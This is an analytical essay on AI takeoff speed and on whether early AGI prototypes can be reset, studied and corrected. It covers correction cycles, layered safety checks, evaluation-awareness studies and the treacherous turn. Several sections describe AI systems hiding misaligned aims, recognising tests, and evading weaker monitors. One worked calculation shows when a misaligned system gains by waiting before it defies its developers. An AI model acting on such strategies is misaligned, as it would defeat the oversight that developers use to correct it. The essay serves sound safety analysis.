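The position rose by about 4.5 in roughly the first four months and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. The scores are therefore consistent with steady improvement on a test whose scores rise steeply with ability. Three points from two companies are far too few to prove this, and scores close to zero are imprecise, but the data give no reason to think that the underlying ability jumped.

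Test scores can rise steeply because success requires many steps in a row to go right. If a game takes 50 moves and any mistake loses it, a model that gets each move right 90% of the time wins 0.5% of games. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time wins about 61%. ARC-AGI-3 does not score games this way, but long tasks generally do require many steps to go right. Someone who looked only at finished games would see the ability appear suddenly, even if accuracy on single moves had improved gradually.

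On the same day, the same GPT-6 Astra model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different set-up, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. Better software around a finished model can therefore bring out a great deal of ability that did not show up in earlier tests, without any new training.

The history of older technologies suggests that large jumps in progress are rare but possible. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, examined 38 historical trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate in at least one measure. The first nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, equal to several thousand years of earlier progress in explosive energy per kilogram. The ten events don't give a reliable base rate for AI, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump.

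Nuclear weapons also show that whether progress looks sudden depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Similarly, the ECI rose smoothly in the summer of 2026 while ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped. For safety, the relevant measure is the specific dangerous ability of concern, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving a tester. If that ability needs a long chain of correct steps, it could go from rare to reliable within two three-month correction cycles without any unusual change in the ECI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

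### Work that is harder to grade

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, so it is less certain how far the gains extend to broader, vaguer work. METR says this focus is one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. As evidence in the other direction, it mentions that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Naam objects to the fast forecasts because he reads the 2026 trend as roughly flat in OpenAI's records of research tasks that its own staff needed done. If he is right, models are improving mainly at what benchmarks measure, and the speed-up in AECI makes AI look closer to running a research programme than it is.

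His evidence deserves weight because it comes from real work, which is the subject of the argument about self-improvement. But people choose which jobs to hand over to AI, a problem that benchmarks avoid. If researchers gave AI harder tasks as it improved, its success rate could stay level while its ability rose. OpenAI's records also cover a different company from the one METR studied, so both findings could be right for the company they cover.

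Anthropic's own figures on messier work suggest faster progress. Its models succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware, which stresses that nobody outside the company has audited the number. Progress was less consistent on a test of whether a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview even though it is the newer model.

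Even the hardest of those coding tasks produces code that somebody can run and check, but there is no similar way to check a decision about which question is worth six months of a team's time. Naam's objection is strongest for this kind of judgment, which neither he nor METR has a good way to measure.

### From today's pace to the stretch after human level

These measurements most directly support the claim that AI can already speed up its own development noticeably, at least at one company and on one kind of task. A year earlier, that was mostly a prediction. None of the measurements comes from a takeoff in Bostrom's sense, since the systems are below superintelligence and people still direct the research.

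The current rate of capability gains doesn't determine how long it would take to get from human level to superintelligence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two are five years apart at the old rate of progress. If Anthropic's pace stayed at double that rate, crossing the gap would take two and a half years. If the pace started at double and doubled again after a year, it would take a year and nine months. If a bottleneck brought the pace back to normal, it would take five years. A benchmark trend from October 2025 to October 2026 is compatible with all three cases, because they differ in how the pace changes once AI does most of the work.

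Time horizons and the ECI may stop working as measures near human level. A time horizon depends on timing a person who can do the task, so it has no meaning for tasks beyond any human. The ECI needs benchmarks that the best models still partly fail and whose answers someone knows or can check. Automatic checking works for mathematical proofs and for code that has to run fast, but not for most scientific judgement or for advice to a government. The graphs might therefore flatten for lack of suitable tests while progress continued at full speed.

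Faster capability gains leave developers less time to correct faults for the same amount of progress. Developers who need three months for a correction cycle used to complete four cycles in the time their models took to make a year of progress. At double the pace, they complete two unless they also shorten the cycle. The three unreleased models METR learned about finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Public information doesn't show whether each model helped to build the next, so the dates don't establish how long a generation takes. But a team that found a fault in the July model and took three months to fix it would have finished at about the time the third model was ready.

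## Can early AGI prototypes be reset, studied and corrected?

A repair that takes three months is still worth making if it also works on the models that come later. The case for leaving most safety work until AGI prototypes exist relies on repairs like that. At its strongest, it has five premises:

1. The first AGIs will be weak and slow compared with their successors.
2. Developers can stop them, restore them and run them again.
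3. Their faults will show while the damage is still small.
4. Each correction will carry over to the next system.
5. Enough correction cycles will fit in before superintelligence.

If all five are true, people who work on AGI safety today are guessing at the faults of a machine nobody has built, and they could learn more from a few months with a prototype. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure*, compares studying weak AI systems to studying human medicine only on lab mice, because the systems may be too simple to show the behaviour that matters. An AGI prototype would be a much better test subject than today's systems, but it might still be too simple to show how a superintelligence would behave.

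### Three versions of the argument

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), opposed slowing AGI research to give theorists time to guarantee its safety. They thought no such guarantee was possible, because an AGI would keep learning and its behaviour would depend on its experience as well as its design. Even someone with the full source code couldn't predict what it would eventually do in a world that nobody fully understands. In their view, people would have to learn about its safety by studying running systems.

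Bieger and colleagues expected early AGI prototypes to be safe at first because an AGI would start out like a baby, with little knowledge and only the resources its developers gave it. To become dangerous, it would need more hardware, software, knowledge or skill, and developers could monitor and block each of these. A baby AGI also couldn't charm its keepers into releasing it or hide how clever it is, which is what people who object to confining an AI usually worry it might do. Bieger and colleagues added that even the most extreme predictions don't involve an AI going from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene. Meanwhile, developers would educate it, for example by teaching it peaceful ways to reach its goals.

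Today's language models learn from a vast body of text before they do any useful work. Unless developers filter the text carefully, it includes material on warfare, hacking and how researchers test AI. Much of the early learning that Bieger and colleagues wanted to supervise has therefore already happened by the time anyone can give the model a task.

An online essay from about 2014, *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, argues that to improve itself explosively, an AI would need access to its own code, resources such as data and hardware, and enough intelligence to use them well. Developers can restrict the code and the resources. The essay expects the first AGIs to lack the intelligence, because in the history of technology, prototypes have usually been slow and fragile compared with later machines of the same kind.

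The first AGI would therefore be "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity". Enrico Fermi's team started up the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, in December 1942, and Trinity was the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. According to the essay, researchers would have several years between the AI equivalents of those two events to study a series of weak AGIs in isolation. They could set traps to catch malicious behaviour, try to read the systems' thoughts, and test whether self-modification weakens the constraints imposed on them.

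One commenter objected that it is hard to choose how often to stop and inspect a system that is improving itself. Stopping too often would keep it from reaching human level in a reasonable time, while researchers who stop it too rarely may miss the moment when it becomes superhuman. The essay's picture of a slow machine is also doubtful for AI that takes a lot of compute to train but little to run. In the worked example from Davidson's model, the company ran 100 million copies of its first AGI. Even if each copy were no cleverer than a person, together they would be far more capable than one.

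Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a version of this argument that doesn't require the first AGI to be weak. His *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is about systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. He assumes that developers won't understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time, and suggests they focus on noticing when they have got it wrong.

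Developers start with a model that has learned from text and fine-tune it (train it further) to be helpful and honest. They audit it several times during fine-tuning, using many methods each time. They might examine its internal states for signs of deception, try to provoke bad behaviour, and read the reasoning it writes out. When they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, such as a scoring rule that rewards cheating. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change the rule and train again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or change plans if the same failure keeps returning. After release they continue to monitor the model, and if they find a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again.

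Bowman is betting that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. He says he is not certain of either.

### How much can the bumpers catch?

Bowman thinks no single check is reliable enough, but that about half a dozen good ones together would be. Suppose each of six checks misses 40% of dangerously misaligned models. If their failures are independent, only 0.4% of these models get past all six. If all six miss the same models, 40% get past. The plan therefore depends as much on how different the checks are as on how many there are.

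Repeated attempts create another problem, which Bowman calls selection pressure. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may end up with a misaligned model that is good at passing the checks. Suppose that the checks together miss 5% of misaligned models and never fail an aligned one, and that each attempt is independent of the last.

| Share of attempts that produce a misaligned model | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
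|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 99% | 17 | 83% |

The checks are equally good in both rows, but aligned models are so rare in the second that most of the models that pass are misaligned ones the checks missed. A developer wouldn't know in advance which row applied, but needing 17 attempts would strongly suggest the second. Bowman accepts that the danger depends on how common misalignment is to begin with. He thinks a set of excellent and varied checks might still work after thousands of rounds, whereas two or three checks might fail after a handful. He would like developers to save some new checks for late in the process.

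Ambiguous results are harder to handle, because a warning sign rarely proves that a model would have done harm. Bowman thinks developers should react if well-informed experts come to see a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's account of its safety approach for favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does say in the same account that it may limit risky models to trusted users or controlled settings. But a company that waits for proof can leave a fault uncorrected even if it shows up early.

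Bowman also sets an upper limit on the plan. Once systems reason substantially better than people, he expects the loop to be less likely to end and a pass to be weaker evidence of alignment. By then he hopes to have aligned, roughly human-level AI researchers that can do much of the safety work. He is relying less on each repair still working in a superintelligence than on those researchers being trustworthy and able to make new ones. That is a more believable version of the fourth premise, but any fault the checks missed would now be in the researchers responsible for the next system.

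His plan also gives developers no reason to wait for a prototype, because someone has to build the checks first and test them on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

### What software allows

The second premise, that developers can stop, restore and rerun a prototype, has the best support. A developer can make a thousand exact copies of a model and run a different test on each. If a test ruins one copy, the others are unaffected. Nobody can do this with a person, and even two aircraft from the same production line differ slightly.

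Exact copies also help researchers in different places work together. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, explains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that neuroscientists who report an interesting neuron soon lose access to it, and that no other team can study the same one. Researchers who study artificial networks can all examine the same neuron for as long as they like.

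Saved checkpoints let a developer find out when a fault arose. Suppose a training run has 64 checkpoints, and the last one has a fault that never went away once it had appeared. Testing a checkpoint from the middle of the run shows which half to search, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the first faulty checkpoint in six tests. The developer can then go back to the checkpoint before it and train two copies from there, one with a suspect set of data and one without. If only the first copy develops the fault, and the result holds up when the experiment is repeated, the data probably caused it.

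It is hard to replay a situation exactly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a model on a busy server can give different answers to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most probable next word. Computers round numbers when adding them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the answer.

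This matters for a fault that appears once in ten thousand runs, because it may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it. Engineers can fix the problem by making the order of addition the same for every batch size, though this usually slows the system down. They can't make events outside the system repeat in the same way. An AI agent that spent a week negotiating with people by email was reacting to their replies, so a replay would need the same people to write the same things again.

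Researchers can also inspect the inside of a model. Olah points out that they can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, then record the same unchanged neurons again. They can read all the connection strengths, which no brain scan can show, and switch off individual parts. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed trees from an image generator's pictures by turning off certain neurons. In another, they blinded a game-playing AI to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact.

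Researchers have complete access to a software model, but being able to read every number in it doesn't mean they understand it. Olah's favourite example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose early visual layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons. The corresponding region of the human brain has about 150 million. Researchers can study a thousand neurons one at a time, but a model that could do most human jobs would be far larger.

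### Aircraft and reactors

Flying became safe largely through trial and error, as investigators found out why aircraft crashed and manufacturers changed the designs. One commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* compares today's AI risk experts to eighteenth-century people trying to plan for air traffic safety. They could have used Newton's mechanics to foresee some of the dangers, but they knew nothing of aluminium, radio or radar. The comparison supports waiting, since most of the useful knowledge came from real aircraft.

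The comparison with aircraft also supports the idea that corrections carry over from one model to the next, because the laws of aerodynamics don't change. A stronger wing joint on one airliner is usually a good idea on its successor. AI developers can be less sure that corrections will carry over, because a new training method can produce a new kind of fault.

The comparison is weakest on how much damage a failure can do. Another commenter replied that humanity can survive a car crash. Humanity can also survive an air crash, however terrible it is for those on board, and can ground other aircraft while investigating the cause. Most AI failures would probably also be survivable and leave time to investigate, but the argument for waiting holds only if this is true of all the early ones.

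OpenAI says it borrows layered defences from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, so that an accident happens only if every layer fails. Aircraft engineers can estimate how likely that is because they know a lot about how each part fails. Unlike aircraft parts, some misaligned models might try to hide their flaws during inspection. Bowman expects developers' understanding of early AGI to be more like today's machine learning, where people often find out what works by trying it, than like aerospace engineering.

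Reactors provide a better example of safety by design. As a commenter on the forum essay explains, a power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, chiefly because it lacks the parts that would force its fuel together. An AI developer can likewise build a prototype without internet access or any way to change its own code. This works well in a laboratory but less well once customers want an AI that can use the internet.

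The Chicago Pile is a less reassuring precedent than the essay suggests. Fermi's team had control rods ready before they started the pile, and its power rose much as he had calculated. A small fraction of the neutrons in a chain reaction also emerge seconds late, which slows the reaction enough for people to control it. The pile was safe because its builders understood these things in advance, not just because it was primitive. AI researchers have no comparable calculation of how capable a prototype can become before experimenting on it is dangerous.

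One commenter on the essay noted that physicists used theory, rather than an experiment, to rule out the possibility that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Another replied that they could do so only because they had learned from smaller experiments. Both points are right. Small experiments improved the theory, and physicists then used it to determine whether a bigger experiment was safe. The reset argument provides for the experiments, but it also needs some theory to determine when to stop.

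Experience doesn't remove the danger either. Another commenter mentions the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl power plant, both products of large, well-funded programmes. Chernobyl's reactor exploded more than 40 years after Fermi started the first nuclear reactor.

### How many cycles fit in?

If each correction cycle removes a share *q* of the remaining faults, the share left after *n* cycles is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For example, if a cycle takes four months and removes half the remaining faults, one eighth of the original faults are left after a year.

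| Time before superintelligence | Completed cycles | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 50% |
| 12 months | 3 | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 6 | 1.6% |
| 36 months | 9 | 0.2% |

A prototype that started with 100 faults would have 50 left after six months and one or two after 24 months. If each repair cycle took only two months, three cycles would fit into six months and leave 12.5% of the faults.

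These figures apply only if the tests can eventually find every fault. If 10% of the faults never show up in any test, about 11% remain after 24 months instead of 1.6%, and more time can't bring the figure below 10%.

The table also leaves out the fact that developers will keep making the prototype more capable. Suppose that every four months of ordinary progress adds five new faults to the original 100. After six four-month cycles about 11 remain, and further cycles can't bring the number below ten, because at ten each cycle removes five faults and adds five. If progress doubles in speed, each cycle spans eight months of ordinary progress and adds ten faults, so the number levels off at 20. Extra time then does little good unless developers repair faults faster or stop adding capability while they catch up.

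Bieger and colleagues take the second option for granted when they write that developers should let an AI develop only as far as they are comfortable with. A commenter on the forum essay doubted that a cautious researcher would get the chance, given pressure from military enemies and business competitors. Bowman concedes that if each round of retraining is slow and expensive, his plan depends on competitors and regulators leaving developers enough time.

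Taken literally, the Chicago Pile comparison implies a fairly generous schedule. The first bomb test came two years and seven months after the pile, which is enough time for seven four-month cycles. By contrast, Anthropic's three unreleased models all finished training within roughly four months.

### The premises that carry the most weight

Public arguments about AI risk tend to center on two of the five premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared, for example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures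 to keep up, and whether people could recover from its failures.

Across all the podcast guests' arguments about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found that 40.1% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts and 11.1% about values. The guests aren't a representative sample of expert opinion, and the researchers don't judge who is right. But their results suggest that evidence about how AI develops could settle more of the dispute than debating what people want from it.

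The reset argument depends most on faults showing while the damage is small and on having time for enough cycles of correction before superintelligence arrives. It has no remedy if a dangerous fault stays hidden until people can't undo the harm, or if superintelligence arrives after too few cycles. Its other premises can partly fail, since prototypes needn't be weak if their faults are visible and the damage is small, a reset needn't be perfect, and Bowman has a fallback if individual corrections stop carrying over. Developers can check the number of cycles by comparing how long repairs take with how quickly new models arrive, but they have no similar way to check whether every dangerous fault shows early, because they know only about the faults that have shown.

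## Which faults would survive resetting and testing?

A fault can survive correction in several ways, and extra time helps with only some of them. The simplest case is damage outside the model, which a reset can't undo.

### What a reset leaves behind

If somebody has stolen a model's parameters, repairing the original doesn't remove the fault from the stolen copy, and the thief may not want the repair. Copies can also spread. If investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each of 100 leaked copies, their chance of finding all 100 is about 0.6%.

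Resetting a model doesn't undo the work it has already done. A developer who discovers on Wednesday that a model went wrong on Tuesday can restore Monday's checkpoint, but the code the model wrote on Tuesday is still in the company's software. If that code runs the safety tests or picks the training data for the next model, the fault can outlast the model that caused it.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) makes a similar point about start-ups. Founders can carry on after a bad mistake, but the next attempt is harder because they have already spent the money and lost some of their investors' trust.

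Besides keeping a prototype off the internet, developers can guard its parameters, review the code it writes before using it, and log everything it does so that they know what to undo. Most of this is ordinary computer security and doesn't require understanding alignment. These precautions become much harder once thousands of companies have given the system access to their email and bank accounts, so the objection is mainly a reason not to release a prototype early.

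### The treacherous turn

Other faults might stay hidden because the system has a reason to hide them. Bostrom calls the extreme case a treacherous turn, in which an AI whose aims differ from its developers' cooperates while they can still correct it and stops once they can't. Until then, the developers can learn very little about its aims from its good record, because an AI that shared their aims would have the same record.

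Yudkowsky gives a human example. Lending someone ten dollars won't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a thief who hopes to handle the billion will return the ten.

A system can have a strong incentive to wait even if its developers might soon replace it. Suppose it has a 1% chance of getting what it wants by defying its developers today and a 60% chance a year from now. If it tries today and fails, they will retrain it and it will lose its aims. Waiting is better if the system has more than a one-in-sixty chance of reaching next year with those aims intact. Frequent retraining weakens this incentive, but removes it only if retraining nearly always changes the system's aims.

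To make a treacherous turn, a system must have a goal that its developers would try to train out of it, and its goals must extend beyond the present task. It must also understand that visible misbehaviour leads to correction, behave well consistently enough to avoid that correction, and have some idea of when it can safely stop. A system that lacks any one of these may still be dangerous, but ordinary tests are more likely to expose it.

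Among the abilities that would help such a system, researchers have mostly studied the ability to recognise a test, which they call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, and the researchers turned the answers into a score for how much the record looked like a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real session 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

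Each company's newest model did best. OpenAI's results rose from 78% to 83%, and Anthropic's rose from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so part of that rise may come from the model's size rather than its release date.

The models were answering direct questions about finished records, so the results show that they can often tell tests from real use when asked. They don't show that models think about this unprompted or act on it. Writing style also affects the scores. In a side experiment on records of real use, which model produced the record explained about 11% of the variation. Judges from all three companies rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

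There is also evidence that models bring up testing unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. They also cite a 2026 study in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed after training aimed purely at capabilities, so this habit may emerge without developers training for it. A Singapore laboratory found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

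Models' awareness of being tested already limits what testers can conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

None of this shows that any model has a hidden aim, since a model can notice that a scenario looks artificial without having one. It might even behave worse in a test than in real use if it recognises that nobody in the scenario is real. But Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signal for being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. In those cases, the model's behaviour depended partly on whether it took the situation for a test.

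The best reply comes from Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, who argues in a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and learn. Gradual capability growth helps most here, because it makes a stage of clumsy deception more likely.

Testers can also catch a model when it mistakes a test for real use. If a model makes this mistake in 1% of tests and misbehaves every time, 500 tests give developers more than a 99% chance of catching it. The chance drops to about 0.5% if the model misbehaves only when it also sees an opportunity that turns up once in 1,000 tasks, in tests as in real use. Developers therefore need tests that contain many such opportunities and still look real. People can help judge whether the tests look real. According to *Probing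 and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an earlier study found that models' judgements of whether a scenario was authentic correlated strongly with people's. Typical giveaways were testing jargon and unusually formal conversation.

The reply works for systems that are still bad at deception, but that stage may not last long enough for developers to learn from it. If each new model is better at recognizing tests, developers may have only a few generations in which a clean test result is good evidence of safety.

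A system could also turn against its developers without having planned to. In the same discussion, a commenter from the AI Futures Project imagines an AI that runs a whole research programme and has long philosophical and strategic conversations with copies of itself. It would encounter many more arguments than it did in testing, and these might change its goals. Beforehand, the AI would have passed even a perfect lie detector test, because it had nothing to hide. Developers would have to run prototypes for long periods under similar conditions to find such a fault, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time.

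### Repairs that hide the fault

Correcting a fault can make it harder to detect. If developers penalise a model whenever a check catches it lying, training can make the model honest or leave only the lies that the check misses. Both changes raise the model's score equally, so the result depends on which is easier for training to make.

The correction-cycle calculation from the previous section can allow for this. There, six cycles left about 11% of the faults, instead of 1.6%, if tests could never find 10% of them. Suppose, in addition, that one repair in ten hides the fault instead of removing it. A system that starts with 100 faults then develops like this:

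| Completed cycles | Faults tests can still find | Hidden faults if every repair works | Hidden faults if one repair in ten only hides the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10 | 19 |

After six cycles, about 11 faults remain in total if every repair works, and about 20 if one repair in ten only hides the fault. In both cases, developers would see the number of detectable faults fall from 90 to one or two, so they could not tell from those tests whether the number of hidden faults had nearly doubled.

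The one-in-ten rate is invented, but some evidence suggests that what a model writes can differ from what it represents internally. Heidari and colleagues studied six models with public parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, where the prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in the model's internal activity as a detector. They then tested it on prompts from real conversations and from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the detector correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of these prompts more than 70% of the time, though at some layers it did worse than chance.

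Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each of six models to prompts from the honesty benchmark and had another model look for signs of evaluation awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The detector's reading also didn't predict which answers would contain a sign. For four of the six models, the reading correlated with these signs no more strongly than a random direction in the model's internal activity did.

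A developer who trained one of these models to stop mentioning tests would therefore have little reason to think it had stopped recognising them. Heidari and colleagues did not try such training, so their results show only that a model's silence about a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised it. They did compare stages of ordinary training in two of the models, and found that the internal distinction already existed after the models had learned from text and became clearer after fine-tuning on examples. In the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% to 6.1% over the whole process.

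Developers can remove the cause of a fault, such as a scoring rule that rewards cheating, instead of penalising the symptom. They can also keep some checks out of training, as Bowman proposes, because these may catch a repair that passes the other checks without removing the fault. Each reserved check becomes less independent once developers retrain in response to its results, so they need a supply of new ones.

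Reading a model's internal states provides another kind of check. Heidari and colleagues showed that pushing internal activity towards the evaluation side of the direction their detector used made the four models they tested mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. But a detector that ranks three pairs in ten wrongly can't clear a dangerous system on its own. Training a model directly against the detector would also be a mistake, because that might hide the fault from the detector as well.

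Deliberately flawed models can show whether a repair works. One team plants a fault in a model and records what triggers it. A second team, without that record, tries to find and remove the fault. The first team then uses the trigger to check whether the fault is gone or just harder to find. Ordinary testing can't show this, because the testers don't know what would trigger the fault.

A few successes would not be enough, though. If the second team really removes the fault from all of 20 flawed models, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a 10% failure rate at that level would take 29 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones. A fault that arises by itself in training may be harder to find or more deeply mixed up with useful abilities.

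Developers therefore have a reasonable answer to the problem of repairs that hide faults, provided they build these methods before they need them. They cannot solve it just by training against the faults their tests catch and stopping when the tests find no more.

### From weak systems to strong ones

A repair that works on one system may fail on its successor. Even testing methods don't always carry over between present-day models. An earlier team had picked five questions that worked well for measuring evaluation awareness in GPT-4.1, then used them on every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could underestimate a model's ability to recognise tests by up to eight percentage points, and that questions chosen for one model could do little better than chance on another. A tester who kept the old questions might have wrongly concluded that a newer model was bad at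 recognising tests.

The results for internal detectors are more mixed. Heidari and colleagues compared the direction that marks evaluation at different stages of training, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the model trained only on text and the first fine-tuned version was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. It was at least 0.998 between later stages. A detector built after the first fine-tuning would probably have kept working, while one built earlier might have needed replacing.

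Yudkowsky's example of failed transfer is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost contact with 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes throughout the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands AI systems nearly as well as NASA understood its probe.

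The difference between today's AI and superintelligence might be much larger than that. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, told Liron Shapira in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* that he expects and fears a shift from language models to systems that learn by reward, more as the brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that this kind of AI will emerge suddenly and be far more capable for the same amount of computing power. If so, a long list of faults fixed in language models might be of little use. Nobody has yet invented the AI he is forecasting, and the forecast weakens the case for early experiments on today's models as much as the case for waiting. Byrnes is responding by studying in advance which reward functions would produce an AI that people could live with.

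Those who expect continuity have a good answer for smaller changes. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders' sympathetic reconstruction of OpenAI's 2023 strategy, describes a chain in which each generation helps align the next. GPT-5, for example, might help align GPT-6. No system in the chain has to control something vastly more capable than itself. The argument assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that systems too weak to be dangerous can still contribute.

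A weaker system that developers trust could also monitor a stronger one, and it wouldn't need to catch every harmful step. If it detects 20% of harmful steps and a harmful plan takes ten steps, it has an 89% chance of detecting at least one, assuming its misses are independent. But if the stronger system can predict which steps the weaker one will miss and takes only those, a ten-step plan is no easier to catch than a one-step plan.

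Any handover from one AI generation to the next could also fail. If each has a 95% chance of passing on the right aims, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%, and at 99% it is about 90%. Developers can improve these odds if they find a bad handover in time to repeat it, but a misaligned generation might be helping to check its successor. A commenter on the reconstruction doubts that people could evaluate the true capabilities of an AI smarter than they are at all, because they would have to ask it questions whose answers they don't know.

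Marks treats transfer as a matter of degree. He thinks the value of work on weaker systems depends on how long developers have with them, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to later ones in the ways that matter. This seems right, and it means gradual progress is only part of an answer. Small steps make each transfer easier, but they can still come too quickly to check.

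### The failure that prevents further correction

Yudkowsky's essay is about failures that allow no second attempt. His first example is the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers had foreseen that things might go wrong, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem, which overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

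He argues that the radio link made the lander easier to repair, but the lander was still on Mars, just as wings keep an aircraft up without making it weightless. An AI developer's ability to retrain a model could also fail, either because of a bug or because a capable system prevents its developers from using it.

Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 to stop a German invasion. France had learned from the First World War, and expected the Ardennes forest to delay an attacker long enough for its troops to move. Germany got through too quickly in 1940, and France fell. The French couldn't, as Yudkowsky jokes, restore a saved game from 1929 and extend the line. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another, but this didn't give France time to rebuild its defences.

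Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody would be left to correct a mistake with a system that could kill everyone, so people must use experiments on systems that couldn't to learn how to survive it. These experiments always differ from the dangerous case in at least one important way, and a system that reasons well may be able to detect which case it is in.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines the decisive moment more precisely, as the first point at which AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. One system might have that ability alone, or several might have it only together. Systems with this ability may not use it, and if they are aligned, people survive the moment, possibly without noticing it.

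The published responses mostly accept that such a moment may come. Before the essay appeared, Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. *Irretrievability* makes clear that he holds only the first. France and NASA both learned from experience, but not enough. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion compares the misunderstanding to telling a painter who worries about covering the rent that selling paintings brings in money.

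The disagreement is about whether people can learn enough. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar, lower-stakes situations. He also thinks people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that. Marks expects work on weaker systems to reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially, and says the essay did not change his estimate.

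That criticism is fair, because Yudkowsky's examples show that a project can fail despite intelligent preparation, but not how likely failure is. As one commenter notes, Germany's plan for getting past the Maginot Line was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky replies in effect that building a safe superintelligence is much harder than the projects he describes, but that claim needs evidence beyond these examples. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects his view that it is more than 98% likely.

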